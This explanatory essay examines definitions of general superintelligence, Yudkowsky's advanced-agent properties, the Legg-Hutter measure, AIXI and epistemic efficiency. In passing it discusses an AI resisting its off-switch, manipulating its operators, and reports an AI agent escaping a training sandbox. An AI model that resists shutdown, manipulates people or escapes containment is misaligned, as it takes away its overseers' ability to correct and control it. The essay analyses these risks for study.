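# General superintelligence: what it would mean, what properties it would have, and when it could arrive quickly

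## What the claim says and where it came from

A general superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far outperform every human at many kinds of mental work. Humans could not suggest any improvement to its work in any field. No such system exists, though several large AI companies now name superintelligence as their goal.

One influential account of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI safety, who set it out around 2017 on Arbital, a website of linked reference articles. In Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* he lists abilities that would make an AI powerful enough to affect large events or to need new safety methods. He calls them advanced-agent properties. The end of his list contains three claims:

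1. A general superintelligence would be strongly superhuman in many domains (better than every human by a large margin) and efficient relative to humans in all of them. Efficient means that it would make no error, in its estimates or its choice of strategy, that a human could predict in advance.
2. It would also have every other advanced-agent property on the list.
3. Compounding returns on cognitive reinvestment could bring such a system about on a short timescale. Cognitive reinvestment is the use of cognitive work to increase the capacity for further cognitive work, and its returns compound when each gain helps to produce the next.

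These claims are logically separate, and someone can accept the first while rejecting the other two. The first mostly defines terms. The second goes further, because a program might answer every question better than any human and still pursue no aims of its own. The third is about how such a system might come to exist. Yudkowsky makes a fast arrival conditional on compounding returns, but he doesn't assert that returns will compound. Someone who thinks they diminish can still expect superintelligence after a long period of ordinary progress.

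*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, also distinguishes superintelligence from the way it is reached. It describes four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up the present kind of system, finding a new kind, combining many AI systems into a collective, and recursive improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Human researchers could in principle pursue any of the first three without much help from AI.

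### The terms, with a chess engine and an assistant

Two familiar kinds of program help explain the vocabulary. A chess engine only plays chess, and the best engines beat every grandmaster. A general assistant is a chatbot like the ones OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. It writes code, translates letters and explains tax rules, and it can also play chess, though much less well than the engine.

A domain is a class of problems within which we can compare performances, such as chess, finding proofs, or persuading people. Where a domain ends depends on which actions count. A chess engine chooses among legal moves. Beating a particular person in tomorrow's match is a wider problem, because the result also depends on how that person slept and how much the prize money matters to them, which the engine cannot represent. So "superhuman at chess" refers only to play on the board, and we can't infer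 from it how well the program would do if it had to win by whatever means the world allows. Yudkowsky calls the widest domain, all of reality with its parts tangled together, the real-world domain.

The engine is a narrow system and the assistant is a general one. Yudkowsky explains the difference on Arbital with animals. A bee can make a hive and a beaver can make a dam, but neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure, as a human can. Generality in this sense is the ability to learn domains that nobody built in and combine them in one plan. It differs from skill, since the engine is extremely skilled but has no generality, and we can imagine a general system that learns everything rather badly.

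Artificial general intelligence (AGI) combines both measures and describes a system with roughly the ability of a median human on most cognitive tasks, but usage varies. Arbital uses the term only for the breadth of learning that separates humans from chimpanzees, whatever the level of performance. Business reporting tends to tie it to jobs. Fortune (2025), for example, described AGI as human-level intelligence across a wide range of work-related tasks. On any of these readings, AGI is a much less demanding standard than general superintelligence, since a median human makes many mistakes that other humans can foresee.

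An agent is a system that runs a loop in which it observes, learns, models the consequences of possible actions, acts, and observes the result. The engine runs a small version of this loop inside a game, usually without the learning. An assistant that answers one question and stops is barely an agent, but the same assistant repeats the loop hundreds of times if it has a web browser, a place to run programs and a task that takes all day. Yudkowsky allows for the possibility of an "advanced nonagent", a powerful program that never runs the loop. Whether such a program could be superintelligent matters a good deal for the second claim.

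Developers can use computing power to train an AI model, which makes it better, or to run it, which gets more work from the model they already have. In training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs score well on some measure. An AI assistant is trained on vast quantities of text and then on practice tasks. Running the model uses the finished parameters, and ordinary use does not change them. A company can run a great many copies of one trained assistant at the same time, each on a different job. It can also get better results on a hard problem by letting a copy work longer, much as a chess engine plays better with more time per move.

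Better algorithms can stand in for hardware. Effective compute takes account of this by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{computing power} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

If a laboratory buys four times as much computing power and its researchers find a method that reaches the same result with half the computation, its effective compute grows eightfold. That does not make the resulting model eight times as capable, because effective compute measures only what goes into a system. How much ability a given increase produces is disputed.

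On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes signs in both hardware and algorithms that an AI could soon improve rapidly. One sign is that the AI has already improved a lot with added hardware and people could still give it many times more. Another is that its programmers are quickly making its algorithms more efficient. He also describes a "hardware overhang", in which developers use huge amounts of hardware to advance a crude early AI, and a later version then uses the same hardware far more efficiently.

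The two programs differ most in cognitive reinvestment, the use of a system's abilities to build a more capable successor. Winning games doesn't produce a better engine, but an assistant that writes software can write the software that trains its successor, and the successor may write it better. The returns may not compound, because the next improvement may also be harder to find than the last.

### What makes an agent "advanced"

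In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) deliberately keeps the word "advanced" informal. He uses it for AI that people have to take seriously, whatever its design and whether or not a philosopher would call it intelligent. In his example, people probably need not worry about an AI trying to stop them from pressing its off-switch until it knows that the switch exists and that pressing it would prevent the AI from achieving its other goals.

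The longer Arbital article breaks this threshold into two abilities. The first is strategic awareness, which means having a world-model that includes the agent's own situation, such as the fact that it runs on hardware people can switch off. The second is consequentialism across many domains, which means choosing actions by their predicted consequences and is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. The chess engine has a little of the second ability and none of the first. It picks moves for what they lead to, but it will never try to prevent a power cut, even though one would make it lose the game, because its model of chess doesn't include its power supply. A general assistant has at least processed a lot of text about computers being switched off.

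Some properties on the list are thresholds that do not depend on how capable humans are. Besides those two abilities, they include modelling other agents' minds, learning new domains, programming, self-improvement, and what Yudkowsky calls pivotal material capabilities, such as a strong mastery of biology or the means to build self-replicating factories. Other properties compare the AI with people. These include cognitive uncontainability, which means that humans cannot survey all the strategies an agent might use, and a grasp of human psychology good enough to manipulate the people who run the system. The list also includes abilities that grow faster than people can respond.

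One reason to expect a general superintelligence to have all of these properties is efficiency. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that an AI that is efficient relative to human civilisation would have any advanced-agent property that humans have. For example, humans know that computers have off-switches, and they make plans that span several domains. A system that could do neither would make mistakes that humans could predict, so it would not be efficient.

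The argument from efficiency supports claims about a system's abilities better than claims about its aims. A person who learns that someone plans to stop her acts on that knowledge because she wants to go on, but a system might foresee every consequence of its own shutdown and care about none of them. The argument also doesn't cover the listed properties that no human has, such as the ability to build self-copying infrastructure at great speed. The case for those has to rest on the system being strongly superhuman in the relevant kind of engineering. Someone who accepts the first claim therefore still has to defend the second separately.

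A reader who commented under the article also objected to its emphasis. The commenter pointed out that many of the hard safety problems Yudkowsky discusses concern agents that are *not* yet efficient, especially in predicting human behaviour. To the commenter, Yudkowsky seemed to switch between describing extremely powerful agents and describing a situation in which most of the difficulty comes earlier, with systems that beat humans at some tasks and lose to them at others. The objection has force, because a system can be dangerous without having every property on the list, and Yudkowsky's own off-switch example requires only two. He allows for this when he warns that people may need to have solved a safety problem by the time an AI first acquires the property that causes it.

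In the article, Yudkowsky judged the machine-learning systems of his day to be nowhere near resisting an off-switch. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Leaving a sandbox is not the same as resisting shutdown, but "nowhere near" no longer seems accurate.

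### From Good's machine to a company goal

The idea predates all of these systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He began by asserting that human survival depends on building one early. He thought the first such machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which fairly describes the models that companies train today. Ultraintelligent machines would then design all the later ones, though he declined to guess what design principles they would use. From this he inferred an "intelligence explosion", the idea from which Yudkowsky's third claim derives.

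Good hoped that superintelligent machines would rescue humanity, but by the time the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the worry was that they would endanger it. Bostrom asked how machines might come to exceed human minds and how people could keep control of them if they did. His book did much to bring the subject to general readers. Yudkowsky shared the concern in his Arbital articles from the same period, where he tried to identify which abilities would create which safety problems.

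Companies then adopted superintelligence as a goal. Safe Superintelligence, a firm founded in June 2024, says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". Time reported that a month earlier he had predicted a "long continuation" between the two, meaning that he did not expect superintelligence to arrive soon after AGI.

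Mark Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work in June 2025 under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted each person to have a superintelligence that knows them well and helps with their goals. By August 2026, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he expected people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years".

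One could make any of these statements without accepting Yudkowsky's first claim. A helper that knows its user well could be very useful and still make mistakes that the user can predict. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, seems to mean something stronger. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes his doubt that humanity could keep control alongside a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He doesn't say how the "1000x" would be measured.

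In the United States, the word now also has a different, official meaning. On 29 September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the federal executive branch. Giella explains that the order keeps the old legal definition, which covers any machine-based system, including the chess engine or a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the older term.

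OpenAI's latest proposal depends on the stronger meaning. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. As a yardstick they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but a single score does not show in which domains a model is ahead of people and in which it still makes mistakes that people could have predicted. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman also do not say where the first limit should be or who would check that laboratories obey it.

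## Definitions of general superintelligence

A definition of superintelligence has to specify which tasks count, which people the machine must outperform, and by how much. The best-known definitions all require ability across a wide range of tasks, but they set very different standards.

Good's wording is the strictest about breadth. His ultraintelligent machine would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Taken literally, "all" excludes a machine that beat everyone at mathematics, strategy and persuasion but wrote worse poems than a good poet. But the comparison is only with individuals, so the machine would not have to outperform an organization such as a university.

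Bostrom's definition is looser, requiring a superintelligence to think far better than humans in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" permits a few weaknesses, though the wording doesn't specify how many, and "of interest" excludes tasks that nobody cares about. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes both definitions while arguing against the view of intelligence behind them. It also quotes Bostrom on a higher level, "strong superintelligence", which would vastly exceed the combined intellectual powers of everyone alive.

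Yudkowsky grades a machine's performance in each domain as subhuman, roughly human-level, weakly superhuman (it always beats most people and usually beats the best), strongly superhuman, or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. He defines a superintelligence as a machine that is strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because no machine can far surpass a careful child at games like noughts and crosses, where perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Without this exception, no machine could qualify as a superintelligence.

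The first of his three claims uses a slightly different standard, which requires a large lead in only many domains but efficiency in every domain. A system that translated poetry only about as well as the best translators might meet this standard if no human could predict its mistakes, but it would fail the standard that requires a large lead in every domain.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) classifies AI systems by performance and generality. It measures performance against adults who already have the relevant skill, so a program's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of those adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than every human. Systems are either "narrow" or "general", where general means covering a wide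 range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Artificial superintelligence is a system that is both general and superhuman.

That cell is easier to reach than Good's wording suggests. Morris and colleagues don't require a system to outperform humans by any particular margin, and they rate it by its minimum performance over most tasks, not all. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since individual humans count as generally intelligent even though they perform unevenly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint that the grid's two columns treat generality as something a system either has or lacks. Their 2025 paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, sets out several levels of generality.

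Genewein and colleagues set the most demanding comparison in a Google DeepMind paper on the route from AGI to superintelligence. They require a system to beat large groups of experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time, or less.

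They also offer a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system is superintelligent if help from a large group of humans makes virtually no difference to its performance. They prefer the expert-group standard. The obsolescence test may be much harder to meet, and its name could mislead, because even a system that gained nothing from human thinking would need people to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

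Definitions of "AGI" differ as well. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, "full" AGI must match or beat top experts at essentially every cognitive task, and superintelligence must outperform collective human expertise. Genewein and colleagues would place that "full" AGI between their own AGI, which is about as capable as a median human, and superintelligence. Two forecasters may therefore give dates for AGI that are years apart because they define it differently, even if they expect the same technical progress.

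### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score for intelligence that has no threshold in it and does not mention humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. A chess game fits this scheme, and so does betting on coin tosses or running a shop. The agent's score is its expected reward in every possible environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

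$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, which mathematically is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that produces observations and rewards. It also contains the goal, because it determines what earns a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
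- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine". The reference machine is a universal computer, one that can run any program.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.
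- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. An agent therefore gains as much from a perfect result in the simpler environment as from perfect results in 1,024 of the more complex ones. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with descriptions of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that.

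The measure gives every agent a single number, which places them all on one continuum. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have worked well scores higher, because almost every environment has some pattern to exploit, and one that also plans a step ahead scores higher still. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below the agent with the table, because chess has a small weight in the measure and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter could not say where a human would fall on this continuum. Genewein and colleagues take the continuum as a reason not to draw a precise line between AGI and superintelligence, as long as there is a large gap between them.

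AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, is at the top of the continuum. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and gives simpler ones higher probability. After each observation, it revises those probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining hypotheses, taking into account later observations and actions. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries something new whenever it expects the information to lead to more reward than it gives up by trying.

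AIXI has the maximum score almost by definition, because the score is the reward an agent can expect in an environment drawn at random according to the weights, and AIXI maximises that reward. An agent built for one particular environment can still beat AIXI there. AIXI cannot be built, because no program can compute $K$ in general, but it can be approximated, and the approximations improve with more computing power. AIXI also begins with no experience, so Genewein and colleagues warn against comparing it with a finished language model. A fair comparison is between AIXI and the method that trained the model, or between the model and an AIXI that has seen the same data.

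The ranking of agents depends on the choice of reference machine. A program written for one universal computer will run on another with the addition of a fixed-length translator, so changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a constant. This hardly matters when measuring the complexity of long strings, and it adds only a limited number of errors when predicting a sequence. But a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million, and an agent, unlike a predictor, can make a mistake it never recovers from.

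Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this worry is justified. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short description, so an AIXI built on that machine considers it very likely. That AIXI will follow the rule as long as it expects more than some tiny reward for doing so. It never finds out that breaking the rule would not end its rewards, because it would have to break the rule to find out. If the rule is bad enough, this AIXI gets close to the lowest possible score on the original reference machine.

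The choice of reference machine also affects the measure itself. Leike and Hutter proved that an ordinary AIXI scores near zero under some reference machines, and that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores near the maximum under some machine. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". The range of possible scores can also have a gap. If one environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight and the agent's first action there decides between full reward and none, no agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999.

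Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are contrived. A natural machine may give sensible rankings, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for naturalness. Markus Müller tried to derive one in 2010 from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the average he was looking for turned out not to exist. Another option is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but the choice of standard machine is also arbitrary. This requirement also rules out little. Ordinary programs need only ten extra bits to run on a machine rigged so that AIXI obeys the foolish rule unless it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to use the universal machine with the fewest internal states. This gives a definite answer, but it is hard to see why that machine's rankings should matter.

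Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally, and concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. The measure still gives a precise account of what it would mean to be good at an ever wider class of tasks. But nobody can use it to determine whether a given system is superintelligent, because it has no agreed reference machine, no known score for humans and no threshold.

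### Four hard cases

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, fails every definition because it can only play Go. Morris and colleagues don't put it in their top narrow category, which includes the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. On the Legg-Hutter measure, AlphaGo should score very low, for the same reasons as Deep Blue. But AlphaGo is a computable agent, so by Leike and Hutter's result it would score near the top under some choice of reference machine. Calling it narrow therefore depends on a prior judgement about which tasks matter.

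Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, so a million copies of a median-human AGI can count as one system. The copies also have plenty of labour. If "tens of thousands" of experts means 30,000, the experts do 300,000 years of work in their ten years. The copies must finish in one year, and at human speed they would do a million years of work in that time.

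Whether that is enough depends on how well quantity substitutes for expertise. A million average readers could check every footnote in a library faster than any team of scholars, but a million average chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to a grandmaster, because few of them would see the best move. The copies therefore fail any definition that requires superiority in every domain, and they probably fail the looser ones. But they might not stay average. A digital system can be copied along with its memory, so every copy could have what any one of them learned. The collective might eventually meet the DeepMind standard this way, though its members would no longer be median by then.

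The definitions differ on whether a system that is superhuman at every skill but one would qualify. Good's definition excludes it because it requires superiority at "all" skills, while Bostrom's requires only "virtually all" and so includes it. Yudkowsky's efficiency version depends less on the size of the weakness than on whether people can predict the system's mistakes at that skill. If they can, the system is not efficient there and does not qualify. Morris and colleagues would probably include the system unless other skills depend on the missing one. They treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality, so a system that lacked only that ability would not qualify. Under the obsolescence test, human helpers would supply the missing skill, and the result would depend on how much this changed overall performance.

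People are harder to beat when they have better tools, including advanced AI. Genewein and colleagues observe that, in the extreme case, humans could win any contest by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. To prevent this, Genewein and colleagues limit their imaginary experts to 2010 technology and stipulate that they could not build a superintelligence within the ten years. The drawback of a fixed date is that, as tools improve, a system could pass the 2010 standard and still be worse than the people of its own time working with their ordinary software.

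Morris and colleagues leave open whether humans may use AI tools in the comparison. They suggest that the answer may vary by task, and that a self-driving car's safety, for example, should be compared with that of a driver who has modern safety aids. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a 2026 paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues, uses unaided humans as the baseline and calls this a simplification. The same question arises for efficiency, since a person who consulted an equally good AI might predict errors that no unaided person could. The right baseline depends on the purpose. Unaided humans are the right baseline when asking whether people could check such a system by themselves, while humans with AI are the right one when asking whether it could outcompete a society that has other AI systems.

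The table gives the verdicts. The last column concerns a system that beats people without AI but loses to people who have it.

| Definition | AlphaGo | A million median-human copies | All but one skill | Beats only people without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | No | No | Not specified |
| Bostrom | No | Probably not | Yes | Not specified |
| Yudkowsky, strongly superhuman or optimal in every domain | No | No | No | Not specified |
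| Yudkowsky, strongly superhuman in many domains and efficient in all | No | Probably not | Only if people cannot predict its mistakes | Not specified |
| Morris and colleagues, top general level | No | Probably not | Probably, unless other skills depend on it | Left open |
| Genewein and colleagues, expert groups with 2010 technology | No | Only if numbers make up for expertise | Yes | Yes, if it beats the expert groups |
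| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | No | Probably not | Only if the skill matters little overall | No |
| Legg-Hutter measure | Very low score, no threshold | Unknown score, no threshold | Depends on the skill's weight | Score does not depend on humans |

### Whether "general" means anything

All the verbal definitions take human abilities as their reference point. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that this makes the word "general" incoherent. In their view, evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as moving about and recognising objects, and people overlook everything else because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but a program on an ordinary computer can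 beat him easily, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

From this they derive a dilemma. If "general" means able to do anything computable, no finite system can be general. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, that no single learning method works best on every problem, and add that a system with limited resources and unlimited tasks has almost nothing left for each task. If "general" means able to do what humans can do, the word is a misnomer, because humans are specialists. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) had already argued that humans are not general intelligences.

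Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They seem to be right, since what a brain could do with unlimited memory is a poor guide to what actual people can do.

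A definition of superintelligence needs only a list of domains and a comparison with humans in each, so it doesn't require humans to be general. The comparison is just as clear in domains where humans are poor. If anything, the Carlsen example supports the idea of superintelligence, because it shows that even the best human chess player is far from the limit. The no-free-lunch theorem is a weaker objection than it seems, because it concerns performance over all possible problems, with no assumptions about which ones will come up, while the problems people care about are a small and highly structured selection. A general system can also use specialised tools, so it need not play chess well itself if it can write and run a chess engine.

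Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. The emphasis on speed of learning is useful, but the word "important" again makes the definition depend on a list of valued tasks, much as Bostrom's "domains of interest" does.

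*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party claiming AGI usually chooses the tasks. A company could similarly announce superintelligence after testing only what its model does well. As a remedy, Morris and colleagues suggest an open-ended test to which other people keep adding tasks in the hope of finding one that the system fails.

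### Whether intelligence has one scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that intelligence can be more or less general, but deny that anyone can rank all minds from less to more intelligent without making arbitrary choices. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are vast numbers of possible goals and environments. To get a single score, someone must divide these into types and decide how much each type counts. One scheme may give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible one gives a very different score. An IQ test doesn't solve this problem, because even if performance on its puzzles correlates with wider abilities in humans, it need not do so in a machine.

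Some researchers call AI "strange intelligence" because they expect it to combine superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would make. On this view, "human-level" is a poor milestone because it shifts whenever machines master something and favours what humans happen to do well. Researchers who favour milestones accept part of this criticism. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes intelligence as multidimensional and treats human abilities as a key reference point. *Keep the Future Human* accepts that there is no single human level but still uses thresholds, because they mark points at which AI would affect society differently.

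A better reply is that superintelligence doesn't require a single scale. Suppose a system scores $a_i$ in each domain $i$ and the best humans score $h_i$. If $a_i \geq h_i$ in every domain and $a_i > h_i$ in at least one, then

$$\sum_i w_i a_i > \sum_i w_i h_i$$

for every choice of positive weights $w_i$. People can disagree completely about how much chess matters compared with persuasion and still agree that the system is ahead. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines superhuman AGI in this way. Such a system outperforms a representative human in at least one game and is never outperformed in any. Expert judges must also never rate its strategy below average, which covers games without a clear winner. Good's definition and Yudkowsky's every-domain version have the same structure, with a large margin added. Chilson and Schwitzgebel leave room for this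 too, since they describe a hypothetical superintelligence as having no significant intellectual deficits compared with humans.

This reply works only for a restricted list of domains. Leike and Hutter also proved that, over all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. A superintelligence could at best match an inert object in an environment that rewards only keeping still, and it would do worse than the object in an environment that punished it for an earlier clever action. The definition therefore needs the phrase "domains of interest", even though this makes it depend on what people care about.

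Even with a restricted list, the comparison cannot rank two systems that each win in some domains, so it cannot show how far an uneven system is from superintelligence. And once a definition allows exceptions, as "virtually all" does, someone has to decide which exceptions are minor, which again requires weighting the domains. The reply also does not refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction that systems with a mixture of superhuman strengths and real deficits are much more likely than a general superintelligence. They argue that humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as human minds and machines are built differently.

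They also conclude that if intelligence has no single scale, it cannot grow exponentially, because there is no quantity to plot against time. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion must therefore plot something else, such as effective compute or performance in a particular domain.

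## Making no mistake a human could predict

The five grades of performance described earlier leave out efficiency, which Yudkowsky's first claim requires in every domain. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* includes efficiency as one of eight levels and illustrates most of them with computer chess.

| Level | Performance relative to people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its operators cannot do | Chess in 1966, against a master |
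| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, but finds some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Sometimes wins and sometimes loses | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Gains nothing from human advice | Chess in about 2016 |
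| Strongly superhuman | Far better, sometimes in ways that shock experts | Go in 2017, which showed the first signs |
| Optimal | Perfect | Checkers in 2007 |

The levels matter because they indicate what to expect from a program. An infrahuman program may surprise its operators with a tactic, but not with its overall results. People can't count on winning a contest against a program at the par-human level or above. A high-human program will probably find any strategy a person would find, and an efficient one certainly will. A strongly superhuman program may win even from a great disadvantage.

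There is little evidence for when chess programs became efficient. In "centaur" chess, a human and a program play as a team, and Yudkowsky had the impression that by 2016 such teams were starting to lose to programs playing alone. In a note, he asked readers for a citation.

### Why the levels can change places

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is an exception to the order of the table, because a program that plays it perfectly is optimal but no better than a careful child. Conversely, in a rich domain, where further search or knowledge keeps yielding better solutions than humans have found, a program can be strongly superhuman but not efficient. According to Arbital, such a program might shock the masters with its strength and still make occasional moves that they can see are wrong.

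A machine can reach these levels out of order because the scale combines several different measurements. "Superhuman" depends on who wins, "efficient" on whether people can improve the machine's play, and "optimal" on how close the machine is to the best possible result. In chess all three rose together over fifty years, but they don't have to.

Even optimal play may leave room for human advice, depending on what "optimal" means. In noughts and crosses, if the first player opens in a corner, the second player must take the centre to avoid defeat, but if the first player opens in the centre, any of four replies is safe. A program that always opened in the centre could play optimally in the sense of never losing, but someone who knew that its next opponent was careless could still suggest a corner for a better chance of winning.

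### Estimates with no predictable error

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines efficiency in two parts, one for an agent's estimates and one for its choice of strategy. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to humans if, given everything humans know, the expected error of its estimate is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{X} - X \mid H] = 0$$

Here $X$ is the true value, $\hat{X}$ is the agent's estimate and $H$ is everything humans know. The expectation is the one well-informed people would have before learning the answer.

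Yudkowsky's example is estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence may not know the exact number, and its estimate may turn out to be 10 per cent too high. Efficiency only means that people had no good reason beforehand to expect the estimate to be too high rather than too low. Suppose an astronomer predicts that it will be 10 per cent too high because the superintelligence will forget that some of the hydrogen has already fused into helium. If she were right, anyone could improve the estimate by dividing it by 1.1. But the superintelligence can also take fusion into account, and could make the same correction before answering.

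The condition becomes stricter if people see the estimate before they judge it. Imagine an agent whose high estimates are always too high and whose low ones are always too low. Its errors might average out to zero, but anyone who saw a particular estimate would know which way to correct it. To exclude this, the definition has to require that

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid H, \hat{X}] = \hat{X}$$

so that people who see the estimate can do no better than adopt it.

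An agent could meet both conditions without knowing more than humans, by repeating the best available human estimate. In a single domain, then, efficiency only guarantees that the agent does no worse than people could. Efficiency in all domains, relative to all of humanity, is formidable because no person or organisation has everyone's best ideas at once.

### The comparison with share prices

Yudkowsky compares epistemic efficiency to the efficient markets hypothesis, as applied to the short-term prices of heavily traded shares. He thinks that anyone who claims to reliably predict 10 per cent changes in the share prices of large American companies a month ahead is mistaken. Prices can be wrong and sometimes correct sharply, but people can't reliably predict when or in which direction. He recommends being at least as sceptical of anyone who expects to beat an efficient agent's estimates.

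The comparison is limited to prices over short periods and people who have only public information, while the definition of efficiency covers everything humans know. Efficiency would also need a different cause. Traders who spot a wrong price can make money by trading on it, and their trades push the price towards the right value. A single AI system has no crowd of competitors who profit from its mistakes, so something else has to remove those mistakes.

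*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner with such a crowd built in. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, which serve as prices. If it gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent, traders can buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The traders are strategies that a computer can work out reasonably quickly. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from it over time. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, so a limited reasoner can have something like epistemic efficiency.

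But their guarantee applies only in the long run. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on the 23rd day, and it would still meet the standard, because the damage from one day is finite. A person looking at its beliefs that day could predict many errors. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe the algorithm as impractical and note that it doesn't make decisions.

Yudkowsky himself stresses that market prices don't make decisions. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to set up a market that would itself design a nuclear reactor at least as good as any that people could suggest. He therefore needs a separate definition for choices of strategy.

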